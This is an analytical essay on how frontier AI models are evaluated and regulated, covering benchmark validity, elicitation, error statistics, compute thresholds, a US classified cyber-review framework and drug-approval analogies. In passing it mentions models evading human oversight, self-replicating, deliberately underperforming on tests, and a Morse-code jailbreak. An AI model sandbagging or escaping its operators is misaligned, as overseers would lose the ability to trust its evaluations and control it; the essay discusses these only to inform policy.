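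Once officials have named the harm, testers need a substitute for it, since they cannot let a model attack a real hospital. They might build a mock network or write questions about computer security. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, compares the problem to psychology, where researchers infer intelligence from test answers because they cannot measure it directly. The inference is only as good as the test's construct validity, meaning how well the test measures what it is meant to measure, and many AI researchers do not check this. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that they mostly report a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself.

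*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) looked for such gaps systematically in 445 papers that introduced a language-model benchmark, selected from 46,114 conference papers. For each paper, 29 specialists answered a standard set of questions. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was said to measure. Most defined what they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 12% took their questions solely from data that was easy to obtain. Scores based on such data can be misleading. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

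The review has limits. Two specialists reading the same paper agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The papers also date from 2024 or earlier and come from academic conferences, so the percentages do not describe the private tests that AISI and others run for dangerous abilities. Still, the percentages are a good reason for regulators not to write a well-known academic benchmark into a rule merely because it exists.

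Popular benchmarks may also leave out abilities that matter to regulators. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort 194,955 questions from six such benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies listed in the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to state falsehoods and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, abilities that could help a model escape its operators' control.

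The choice of benchmarks explains much of that zero. The six test general knowledge, reasoning, common sense, bias and truthfulness, and one of them supplied 59% of the questions. Dedicated tests already existed, including RepliBench, a self-replication benchmark that AISI had published a few months before. Caban greatly overstates the finding by applying it to "the entire public benchmark corpus". The narrower finding is still useful because it means a developer cannot satisfy the EU's code by submitting the familiar scores it already advertises.

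### Drawing out the model's ability

Testers can improve a model's performance by rewording prompts, supplying tools, allowing more computing time or training it further. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, treats this elicitation as an experiment in which testers change one setting after another and record the effect. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning the set-up on 70–80% of the question set, and reporting a score only on the remaining 20–30%, which nobody looked at during tuning.

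Keeping the questions used for tuning separate from those used for the reported score stops testers from fitting their set-up to the quirks of particular questions and then overstating the model's ability. However, it leaves only 60 to 90 questions in a collection of 300, or 20% to 30%, for the reported score. NAAIMES calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and a tester with thousands of questions can use a much smaller share for tuning.

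In safety testing, understating a model's capability is usually a greater worry than overstating it. A model may fail a task because it refused, misread the required format or ran out of its allotted computing time. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the computing limit changed the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks agents could solve and the apparent speed of progress. A well-funded attacker may therefore get more out of a model than its evaluators did.

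This is why a low score is weaker evidence than a high one when elicitation was poor. A model can easily fail a task that it is able to do, but it will seldom complete a hard task that is beyond it. Suppose officials believe, before any test, that there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. Skilled testers would get a high score from 90% of models that have the ability, and careless testers from only 30%. Both would also get a high score from 2% of models that lack it, through luck or faulty marking. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives these results:

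| Probability that the model is dangerous | Skilled elicitation | Poor elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% | 20% |
| After a high score | 92% | 79% |
| After a low score | 2.5% | 15% |

The 15% comes from comparing two groups. Out of every 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and careless testers miss 140 of them, while 784 of the 800 harmless models also score low. So 140 of the 924 low scorers are dangerous. A high score is alarming whoever ran the test, but a low one from careless testers hardly changes what officials believed beforehand. They need the record of what the testers tried as much as the score. (High scores can mislead too, if the model cheated or saw the questions during training, a problem for a later section.)

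### Scoring the answers

Even a simple marking rule can produce misleading scores. Caban cites a benchmark for agents that handle airline bookings, where an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. In some tasks, the customer asked for a change that the airline's policy forbade, so leaving the booking alone counted as the right answer. Testers can catch this by running a do-nothing agent first and treating its score as the floor. On a similar benchmark for shops, success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model simulated the customer.

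When a task has no single correct answer, another language model often marks the responses. NAAIMES recommends checking a representative sample of its marks against human judgement. Raw agreement is a poor guide, because two markers who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. Statisticians therefore use statistics that subtract the agreement expected by chance. Of 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no such statistic. Even strong agreement does not show that the marks are correct, since two markers can share the same mistaken idea of a good answer.

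A model's success rate also depends on how many attempts are counted. A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. The 65% figure applies to a hacker who can easily retry and see at once whether an attack worked, while the 10% figure applies to a nurse who asks a medical question once. Evaluators could honestly report either number for the same model, so a rule that refers to a "success rate" has to specify the number of attempts.

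### Stating the uncertainty

The questions in a test are a sample of those the testers might have asked, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. If a model passes a share p of n independent questions, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side. A model that passes 180 of 300 questions has a pass rate of 60% and a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 54% to 66%. Halving its width would take four times as many questions.

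Test questions are often related, however. If ten of them concern the same hacking scenario, a model that misunderstands the scenario may fail all ten. For groups of m questions whose results have a correlation of ρ within each group, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With 30 groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, that factor is 1.92. The interval in the example widens to 49–71%, and the 300 questions carry only as much information as 81 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), by a researcher at Anthropic, found that this correction could more than triple the standard error on popular benchmarks. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmark papers used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test to compare results.

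The formula doesn't work when a model never fails in testing, because an observed failure rate of zero makes the standard error zero too, as if the testers were certain. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the highest failure rate consistent with the data at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

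Suppose testers send a model 300 harmful requests and it refuses every one. The upper bound on its failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. If the public then sends it a million similar requests, the test is compatible with as many as 10,000 harmful answers. That is a limit and not a forecast, and the true number may be zero. But the test can barely distinguish zero from several rates that would matter a great deal:

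| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 trials | Expected failures in a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 100 |

Testers would need 300,000 trials without a failure to bring the limit down to ten failures per million requests, and three million to bring it down to one. Three million is more requests than the model will face in use. Automated testing makes 300,000 trials conceivable for short questions, but not for tasks that take an agent hours.

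The bound in this example depends on both the "independent" and "similar" assumptions. If the 300 requests were 30 requests that testers had each reworded ten times, and the model treated all the rewordings alike, the bound would be about 10%, or 100,000 failures. Malicious users also look for wording that works instead of picking requests at random, and once they share it, the model may fail every time. The system that gave bomb-making instructions in Morse code would have passed any number of trials in plain English.

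### Comparing the result with a threshold

A rule might treat a model as dangerous if it can pass 50% of a set of tasks. Suppose a model passes 46% of 300 independent tasks, with a 95% interval of about 40% to 52%. Because that interval includes 50%, a developer required to show that the model is below the threshold would fail, and so would a regulator required to show that it is above. The rule therefore has to assign the burden of proof as well as set a threshold. The same applies to fixed pass marks such as China's.

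Decision theory offers a way to choose. Let p now be the probability that the model is dangerous. Acting against a harmless model is a false alarm, and failing to act against a dangerous one is a miss. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, while the expected cost of not acting is p times the cost of a miss. Acting is cheaper when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

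Suppose that delaying a harmless model would cost $100 million in lost benefits, and that releasing a dangerous one would cause $1.9 billion of damage. The threshold is then 100/(100 + 1,900), or 5%. Under the rule, the model in the earlier table that scored low under skilled elicitation should be released, because its 2.5% probability of danger is below the threshold. The model that scored equally low under poor elicitation should be held back, because the expected cost of releasing it is about $288 million, against $85 million for delay, though a better test would often cost less than either.

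The calculation also explains why a developer and a regulator can disagree about the same evidence even when both are sincere. If the developer bears the whole cost of delay but expects to pay for only a tenth of any damage, its threshold is 100/290, or 34%. It would therefore release the model at a 15% probability of danger, and the regulator would not.

Officials should not mistake the model's failure rate for p. A bound of 1% on harmful answers only limits how often the model gives them, and the probability that the model will cause serious damage depends on much else. The costs are also rough guesses, and for the worst hazards they are large enough to outweigh the test evidence. If a miss would cost $1 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.01%, far below the 2.5% that remains after the model scores low in tests by skilled testers. No realistic test of ability could justify release on those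 figures. The developer would need other evidence, such as proof that its safeguards hold even if the model has the ability.

### From the test to the world

An accurate measurement of a dangerous ability still leaves open how much harm the model would add. In simplified form,

added harm = N × (q₁ − q₀) × H,

where N is the number of people who attempt the harmful act, q₁ is their chance of success with the model, q₀ is their chance without it, and H is the damage from each success. A benchmark score bears loosely on q₁ and says nothing about q₀. If a criminal can already find the same instructions with a search engine, the difference may be close to zero even for a model with an excellent score.

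Researchers can estimate how much a model helps people with a task by running an uplift study, in which some people attempt the task with the model and others without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran one in hazardous biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025 they randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled a procedure for constructing viruses. In the group with language models 5.2% completed the core procedure, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference easily explained by chance. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

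Such evidence is much more expensive and slower to produce than a benchmark, which can run overnight. By the time the trial's results came out in February 2026, developers had released stronger models than the ones the novices had used.

### "Declare and Justify"

A score alone leaves out most of this reasoning. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulation should require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. A developer who says that its model cannot help criminals break into hospitals would have to defend at least three assumptions: that it has considered all the serious routes to that harm, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real attack, and that no attacker will get much more ability out of the model than the testers did. Developers who use today's results to make predictions about their next model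 must also assume, for instance, that warning signs will appear early enough for somebody to respond.

Barnett and Thiergart would have regulators halt development when tests reveal unacceptable danger or when a developer cannot adequately justify its assumptions. The second condition is more radical. Under most existing arrangements, a low score is reassuring until an outsider finds a flaw in the test, and outsiders rarely see enough to find one. Under this proposal, regulators would disregard a low score until the developer had explained why they should believe it. The case for this is strong when elicitation is in doubt, because the careless test in the earlier example left most of the original danger in place.

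Whether a regulator could apply the proposal depends on which assumption is involved. An inspector can test the assumption about elicitation by giving a second team the same model, a larger computing budget and a few weeks, and seeing whether the score jumps. AISI's finding about computing limits suggests that it sometimes would. The assumption about test tasks can also be checked, at greater cost. If researchers run both the cheap test and a realistic mock attack on several models, and one model fails the test but completes the attack, the assumption is false. In biology, uplift trials can test the same assumption.

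No experiment can confirm that a list of threats is complete. Investigators can compare a list of ways people might misuse a model with past crimes, but they have only a short record of models acting against their operators' wishes. Such a model might also find a route nobody thought of or deliberately do badly on the test. A regulator could ask independent experts to search for omissions and require an update after every serious incident, but it could not honestly certify that the list was complete.

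The greater difficulty is deciding when an assumption has been "adequately" justified. Barnett and Thiergart themselves hold that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well. A strict regulator who accepted this would have to stop much of frontier development at once, while a lenient one could approve any well-written document. Opponents can fairly call the strict version a moratorium imposed through paperwork. Supporters can answer that officials should not rely on tests to permit something dangerous if nobody can show that the tests work. That answer is persuasive for hazards where a miss would be catastrophic, but much less so for moderate ones, where the harm from a false alarm weighs heavily in the decision.

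A workable rule would set out in advance what evidence each assumption needs, and require more as the possible damage rises. For elicitation, it might require a second attempt by an independent team with ten times the computing budget, and treat the first score as unreliable if the second exceeded it by more than a set margin. Setting the margin would take judgement, but developers would know it beforehand and a court could review it.

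Parts of this already exist. California's SB 53 lets developers design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, which public bodies can then check. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail in developers' safety frameworks among the choices the state still has to make, and a list of declared assumptions would fit in those frameworks. But SB 53 relies on fines and gives no official the power to halt development. The EU's code of practice comes closer to demanding justification because, as NAAIMES notes, it requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result is sound on its own terms), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility.

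OpenAI, one of the companies that such a rule would bind, has endorsed part of the idea. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, the reasoned arguments from evidence used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous. A regulator that adopted this standard would face the same problem of deciding whether the evidence was adequate, and would have to decide while the training run was on hold.

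## Deciding which models come under government review

Regulators could not demand extensive evidence about every model. Developers publish thousands a year, and most can do little harm, so a law needs a simple way to pick out the few that deserve scrutiny. EU and California laws select models by the amount of computation used to train them. The US federal government instead uses a test of hacking ability, which it keeps secret.

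### Counting training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

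Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives a training compute of 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure Meta published. That is nearly four times the 10²⁵ threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk, but only 38% of the 10²⁶ threshold above which California's SB 53 treats a model as a "frontier model". Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold with a model of the same size.

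*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that compute is measurable, knowable before training and tied to expensive hardware. These properties appeal to lawmakers. A developer must settle the model's size and the amount of training text before reserving chips, so it can tell months ahead whether a rule will apply. Two accountants with the same records would calculate nearly the same figure. Small errors rarely matter, since an estimate 30% too high or too low would leave Llama on the same side of both thresholds. Compute also stays the same however badly a model does on a test.

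### Why compute drifts from capability

In December 2024, five months after Llama 3.1 405B, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and the compute formula counts only those. For 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold and less than a tenth of Llama's total. A rule based on that threshold alone would have covered Llama but not DeepSeek-V3, which matched or beat Llama on most standard tests in DeepSeek's own comparison.

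DeepSeek's saving was unusually large, but the direction was normal. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that pace holds, a capability that now takes k times the threshold slips below it after

t = 8 × log₂(k) months.

For a model like Llama, with k = 3.8, this is about 15 months. Even a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fall below the EU's compute threshold in 27 months.

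Developers can also pass on a large model's abilities through distillation, in which a smaller model trains on the larger one's answers. The recitals of the AI Act partly close the gap this leaves in compute thresholds by counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data. This approach is harder to apply when a developer trains a model on answers that a rival's customers have posted online.

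A third source of drift is computing at the time of use. A model may solve a harder problem if it can reason at greater length or make many attempts and keep the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses these methods. Those figures are illustrative, not measured, but neither the EU threshold nor the 10²⁶ reporting line in President Biden's revoked 2023 order counts computing at the time of use.

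The same threshold also catches models that need no special attention. GPT-4 was probably the first model to pass 10²⁵, in 2023, and by June 2025 Epoch had identified more than 30, some of which are now far behind the frontier. The European Commission can change the threshold, but no single number can correct both errors. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, since dangerous abilities will soon need less than 10²⁵ operations, while the growing number of large but mediocre models is a reason to raise it. Ansari and De Mooy therefore both treat compute as a first screen that other evidence must supplement.

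### Classifying by capability

Under the EU AI Act, the legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above the Act's threshold creates only a presumption that it does. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

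The Commission could have used the criteria in Annex XIII to designate DeepSeek-V3, but the annex doesn't specify how much each criterion counts, and it sets no thresholds except for the number of business users. A developer therefore can't tell from the list whether the Commission will designate its model. However, a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold can present evidence that the model poses no systemic risk, and one whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months.

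Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to make such judgements more systematic in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (2025), written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. In their framework, evaluators would list broad cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and comprehension, choose tests for each, and measure the model's level on every ability. They would then compare the results with thresholds for breadth, to determine whether the model is general-purpose, and for height, to determine whether it is among the most capable.

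The difficult step is putting different tests on a common scale. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) does this with 18 scales that describe what a question demands, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. A language model rated about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, much as METR defines its time horizon. A law could then require review of any model that reaches, for example, level 4 on 12 of the 18 scales.

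Such a rule would not depend on how a developer obtained an ability, so it would still work if training became more efficient. The choice of level 4 would still be arbitrary, and a profile of general abilities is only indirect evidence about any one hazard. The rule would miss a model that was superb at breaking into computers but poor at everything else. The United States has the opposite problem because it tests for that one hazard.

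### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to produce two things.

The first is a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. He must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but he does not need their agreement. Agencies share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer is not guaranteed to see its own result.

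The second is a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose the partners together. The public may wait longer than a month, since the partners' early access comes after the 30 days.

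An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for testing. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Trump rejected that draft hours before a planned signing in May because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, the White House adviser who had reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases. But the shorter period gives testers a third of the time to draw out the model's abilities, so a low score is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

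The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the order did not define a covered model and relied on existing budgets. It added that coverage could have gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short to find the risks. The law firm Cooley's summary, *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, notes that the order does not deal with AI governance beyond cybersecurity. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would therefore not qualify.

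The White House went through the finished framework with companies on 4 August, and the public knows its contents only through leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing several people briefed on the meetings, reported that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define state-of-the-art capabilities or national security risk. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access.

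Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. This makes the results more relevant to the product customers will receive, but it fits poorly with the order's reference to models "under development". It also does nothing about problems that arise earlier, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in.

The phrase "state-of-the-art" sets a relative threshold, so only the leading models qualify for review. Under an absolute threshold, every model that could break into a hospital's network would qualify, and the number would grow each year. A relative threshold keeps the workload manageable, but a model that only matched last year's best model at hacking would escape review even though it was just as dangerous, unless defenders had fixed the vulnerabilities in the meantime. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities has the same weakness.

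Excluding open models, which anyone can download, leaves a larger gap. A developer can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards to it later, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied, so a check before release matters most for open models. The framework also has no power over foreign developers. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026), a lobbying firm's AI specialist said it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," two advanced Chinese models. The NSA apparently wants wider coverage, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in late August in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, though the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

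### The releases affected so far

The clearest government interventions came before the framework existed. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which had advanced hacking abilities, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from the public. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to De Mooy. The department used its export powers rather than the June order, so the order's lack of a licensing power did not protect Anthropic.

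Two weeks later, OpenAI planned an open launch of GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it instead released the model on 26 June to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI complied but said officials should not control access in this way permanently. The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch, according to Coleman (2026, *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*).

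The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* infers that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a harsh critic of the administration, but the timing supports its reading, and it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The inference is weaker for what followed, because two cases within a month show that officials could pressure developers before a process existed, but not how they use the process now.

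OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after a government review. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the government had asked for no changes, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Sam Altman said that the release had taken longer than he hoped, but did not publicly blame the review. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and blocked access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Officials may have been satisfied with those safeguards, their test may have been lenient, or they may have had too little time. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the government has published neither a result nor a standard.

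### The dispute over secrecy

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a group that favours light regulation of technology, objected on the day of the signing that a company can decline the programme but not the label. In a post that Breaking Defense quoted, he wrote that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The label creates no legal duty by itself, so the harm to companies is modest for now. It would be much greater if another agency used the label to justify export controls, or if customers began to rely on it.

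Smaller developers have a more immediate complaint. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft in July, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), whereas companies not invited to the August meeting learned nothing officially. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that these companies must decide whether to join a scheme whose terms they have not read. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the document published. One critic quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) wanted the work done in an agency outside the national security apparatus, "where it can be seen and questioned".

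Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that the White House would not publish the framework. The White House declined to comment. There is still a serious case for keeping the benchmark secret. A realistic hacking test may contain flaws that software makers have not yet fixed, and the choice of tasks could reveal what the NSA knows how to do. If the questions were published, they could also enter a model's training data and raise its score without any gain in ability. A developer that wanted to avoid the label could train its model to fail them.

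These reasons apply to the test questions, less strongly to the threshold, and hardly at all to the procedure. Attackers learn nothing useful from knowing when the 30 days begin, who can extend them or how a company may object. According to Constantin, the benchmark and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. The framework may still contain sensitive details, such as how the government stores a model, but officials could remove those and publish the rest.

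De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay secret and cites export controls as a precedent. For decades the government published limits such as encryption key length, so that companies knew their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified. She wants officials to publish the kinds of ability that trigger review and the standard of evidence. A developer would receive written reasons, subject to narrow redactions, and could appeal to a different authority.

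The comparison with encryption is only partly sound, because an engineer can tell the length of a key from its design but nobody can tell how well a model can hack from its design. A capability test therefore can't reliably meet De Mooy's demand that a developer be able to predict, before training ends, whether its model will be subject to review. Officials could come close by publishing a compute screen, as she suggests, or practice tasks that resemble the secret ones. A developer could use either to check its model during training.

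Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, sued for the government's records and obtained 132 pages in September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost all the substance was redacted. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unknowns including which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

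### Outside assessors

Even a test that must stay secret can involve outside assessors. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it. In October, it proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These non-profit laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and cybersecurity staff. Their contracts restrict work for others, so they would not depend on money from the developers whose models they assessed. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud computing services that outside assessors have checked.

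The proposal would address the risk of technical error, because an assessor with clearance could check whether the benchmark measures hacking ability or something easier, and whether the threshold makes sense, without exposing the questions. It would do less about the concentration of authority. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already pays them, so they would be independent of the developers but not of the government. The proposal also would not give developers a right to see or challenge their results.

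The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. NIST could start on this at once, since eligibility doesn't depend on the secret test. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with early access and found no published explanation of how officials chose them. Early access to a powerful model helps organisations defend networks and get ahead of competitors, so the lack of criteria leaves room for favouritism.

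### Comparing the two kinds of threshold

A rule for deciding which models to review can fail by including a harmless model or omitting a dangerous one. The table compares three possible criteria, which are compute, an openly described capability test, and the classified American capability test.

| | Training compute | Public capability test | Classified cyber benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| False inclusions | Large but mediocre models | Models that have seen the questions | Few, if the test is sound, but outsiders cannot check |
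| False omissions | Efficient or distilled models, and those that gain ability from computing at the time of use | Models that testers failed to draw out, or that developers trained to fail | The same elicitation failures, open and foreign models, and hazards other than hacking |
| Timing | Before training | Once there is a model to test | Once there is a model to test, and only if the developer submits it or officials can obtain it |
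| Openness to challenge | High, given the developer's records | Moderate, since experts can repeat the test | Very low |

All three kinds of threshold apply to one model at a time. De Mooy warns that risk increasingly comes from many models working together with tools and shared memory, and that reviews of single models will not capture it. A company could build such a system from models that each fall below every threshold.

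Combining a compute threshold with a capability test helps, but the order of the two and the level of the threshold matter. Suppose 200 models appear in a year and ten have dangerous hacking abilities. Eight of the ten exceed the compute threshold, along with 22 harmless models. Skilled testers then examine those 30 and, as in the earlier example, identify 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 2% of the harmless ones. They would find about seven dangerous models and miss about three, including the two below the threshold. Testing all 200 would reduce the expected misses to one but take almost seven times as many evaluations.

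A lower compute line is a better compromise. If it let through all ten dangerous models and 60 harmless ones, testers would have 70 models to examine and would again expect to miss only one. A screen should therefore err towards including too many models, because each harmless model it lets through adds only one evaluation, while later tests can't catch a dangerous model it has excluded. By this reasoning, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ is a better screen than California's 10²⁶, though even 10²⁵ will eventually be too high as training gets cheaper.

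Under both laws, however, crossing the threshold brings legal duties, not just an evaluation. This places a greater burden on the developer of a model that is wrongly included, and it gives developers a reason to press for a higher threshold. California reserves its heavier duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. This reduces the burden on small firms, but it also means that their models carry lighter duties even when they are equally dangerous.

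## Deciding whether a model may be released

A test can decide whether a model is released only if an official has the power to refuse release and the law establishes whether to release the model when the evidence is inconclusive. Evidence is often inconclusive. For example, a low score from careless testers doesn't prove that a model is either dangerous or safe. American drug law has dealt with such cases in three different ways since 1906, and the AI bills before Congress in late 2026 repeat much of that history.

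### How medicines came to need approval

Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, companies could sell medicines without testing them. To remove one from sale, the government had to prove in court that it was adulterated or mislabelled. In 1937 a company in Tennessee dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. More than 100 people died. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that they contained alcohol, and they did not.

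A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who reviewed it, found the safety data inadequate and kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Meanwhile doctors abroad discovered that the drug was causing severe birth defects. If Kelsey had done nothing, the company could have started selling thalidomide in the United States. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a company could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it, and had to show from controlled studies that the drug worked.

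Those studies proceed in stages. Before giving a new drug to people, a company sends the FDA its animal data and trial plan, then waits 30 days in case the agency objects. Phase I trials usually involve 20 to 100 people and look for toxic effects and a safe dose. Phase II trials involve up to several hundred patients, and Phase III trials involve 300 to 3,000. About one in ten drugs that enter Phase I reaches the market, and most of the others fail before many people have taken them.

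The company must also specify in advance which outcome will decide whether a trial has succeeded. Otherwise it could measure 20 unrelated outcomes for a useless drug and have a 64% chance that at least one would look statistically significant at the usual 5% level. This requirement may make a large difference. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, when researchers seldom registered their main outcome publicly, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Ordinary care had also improved, which makes a new treatment's benefit harder to show, but that is unlikely to explain so large a drop. An AI developer is instead tempted to understate a dangerous ability, which it could do by testing the ability with several set-ups and reporting the lowest score.

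### Where AI may not fit

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, asked whether this system would work for frontier models. They define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a power to veto, and argue that each strengthens the other. Companies follow the FDA's testing rules because it can refuse their drugs, and the tests give the FDA grounds for refusing. The system also relies on companies wanting the regulator's good opinion when they next apply, since they earn most from their newest drugs. AI developers probably have a similar incentive, because their older models lose value quickly.

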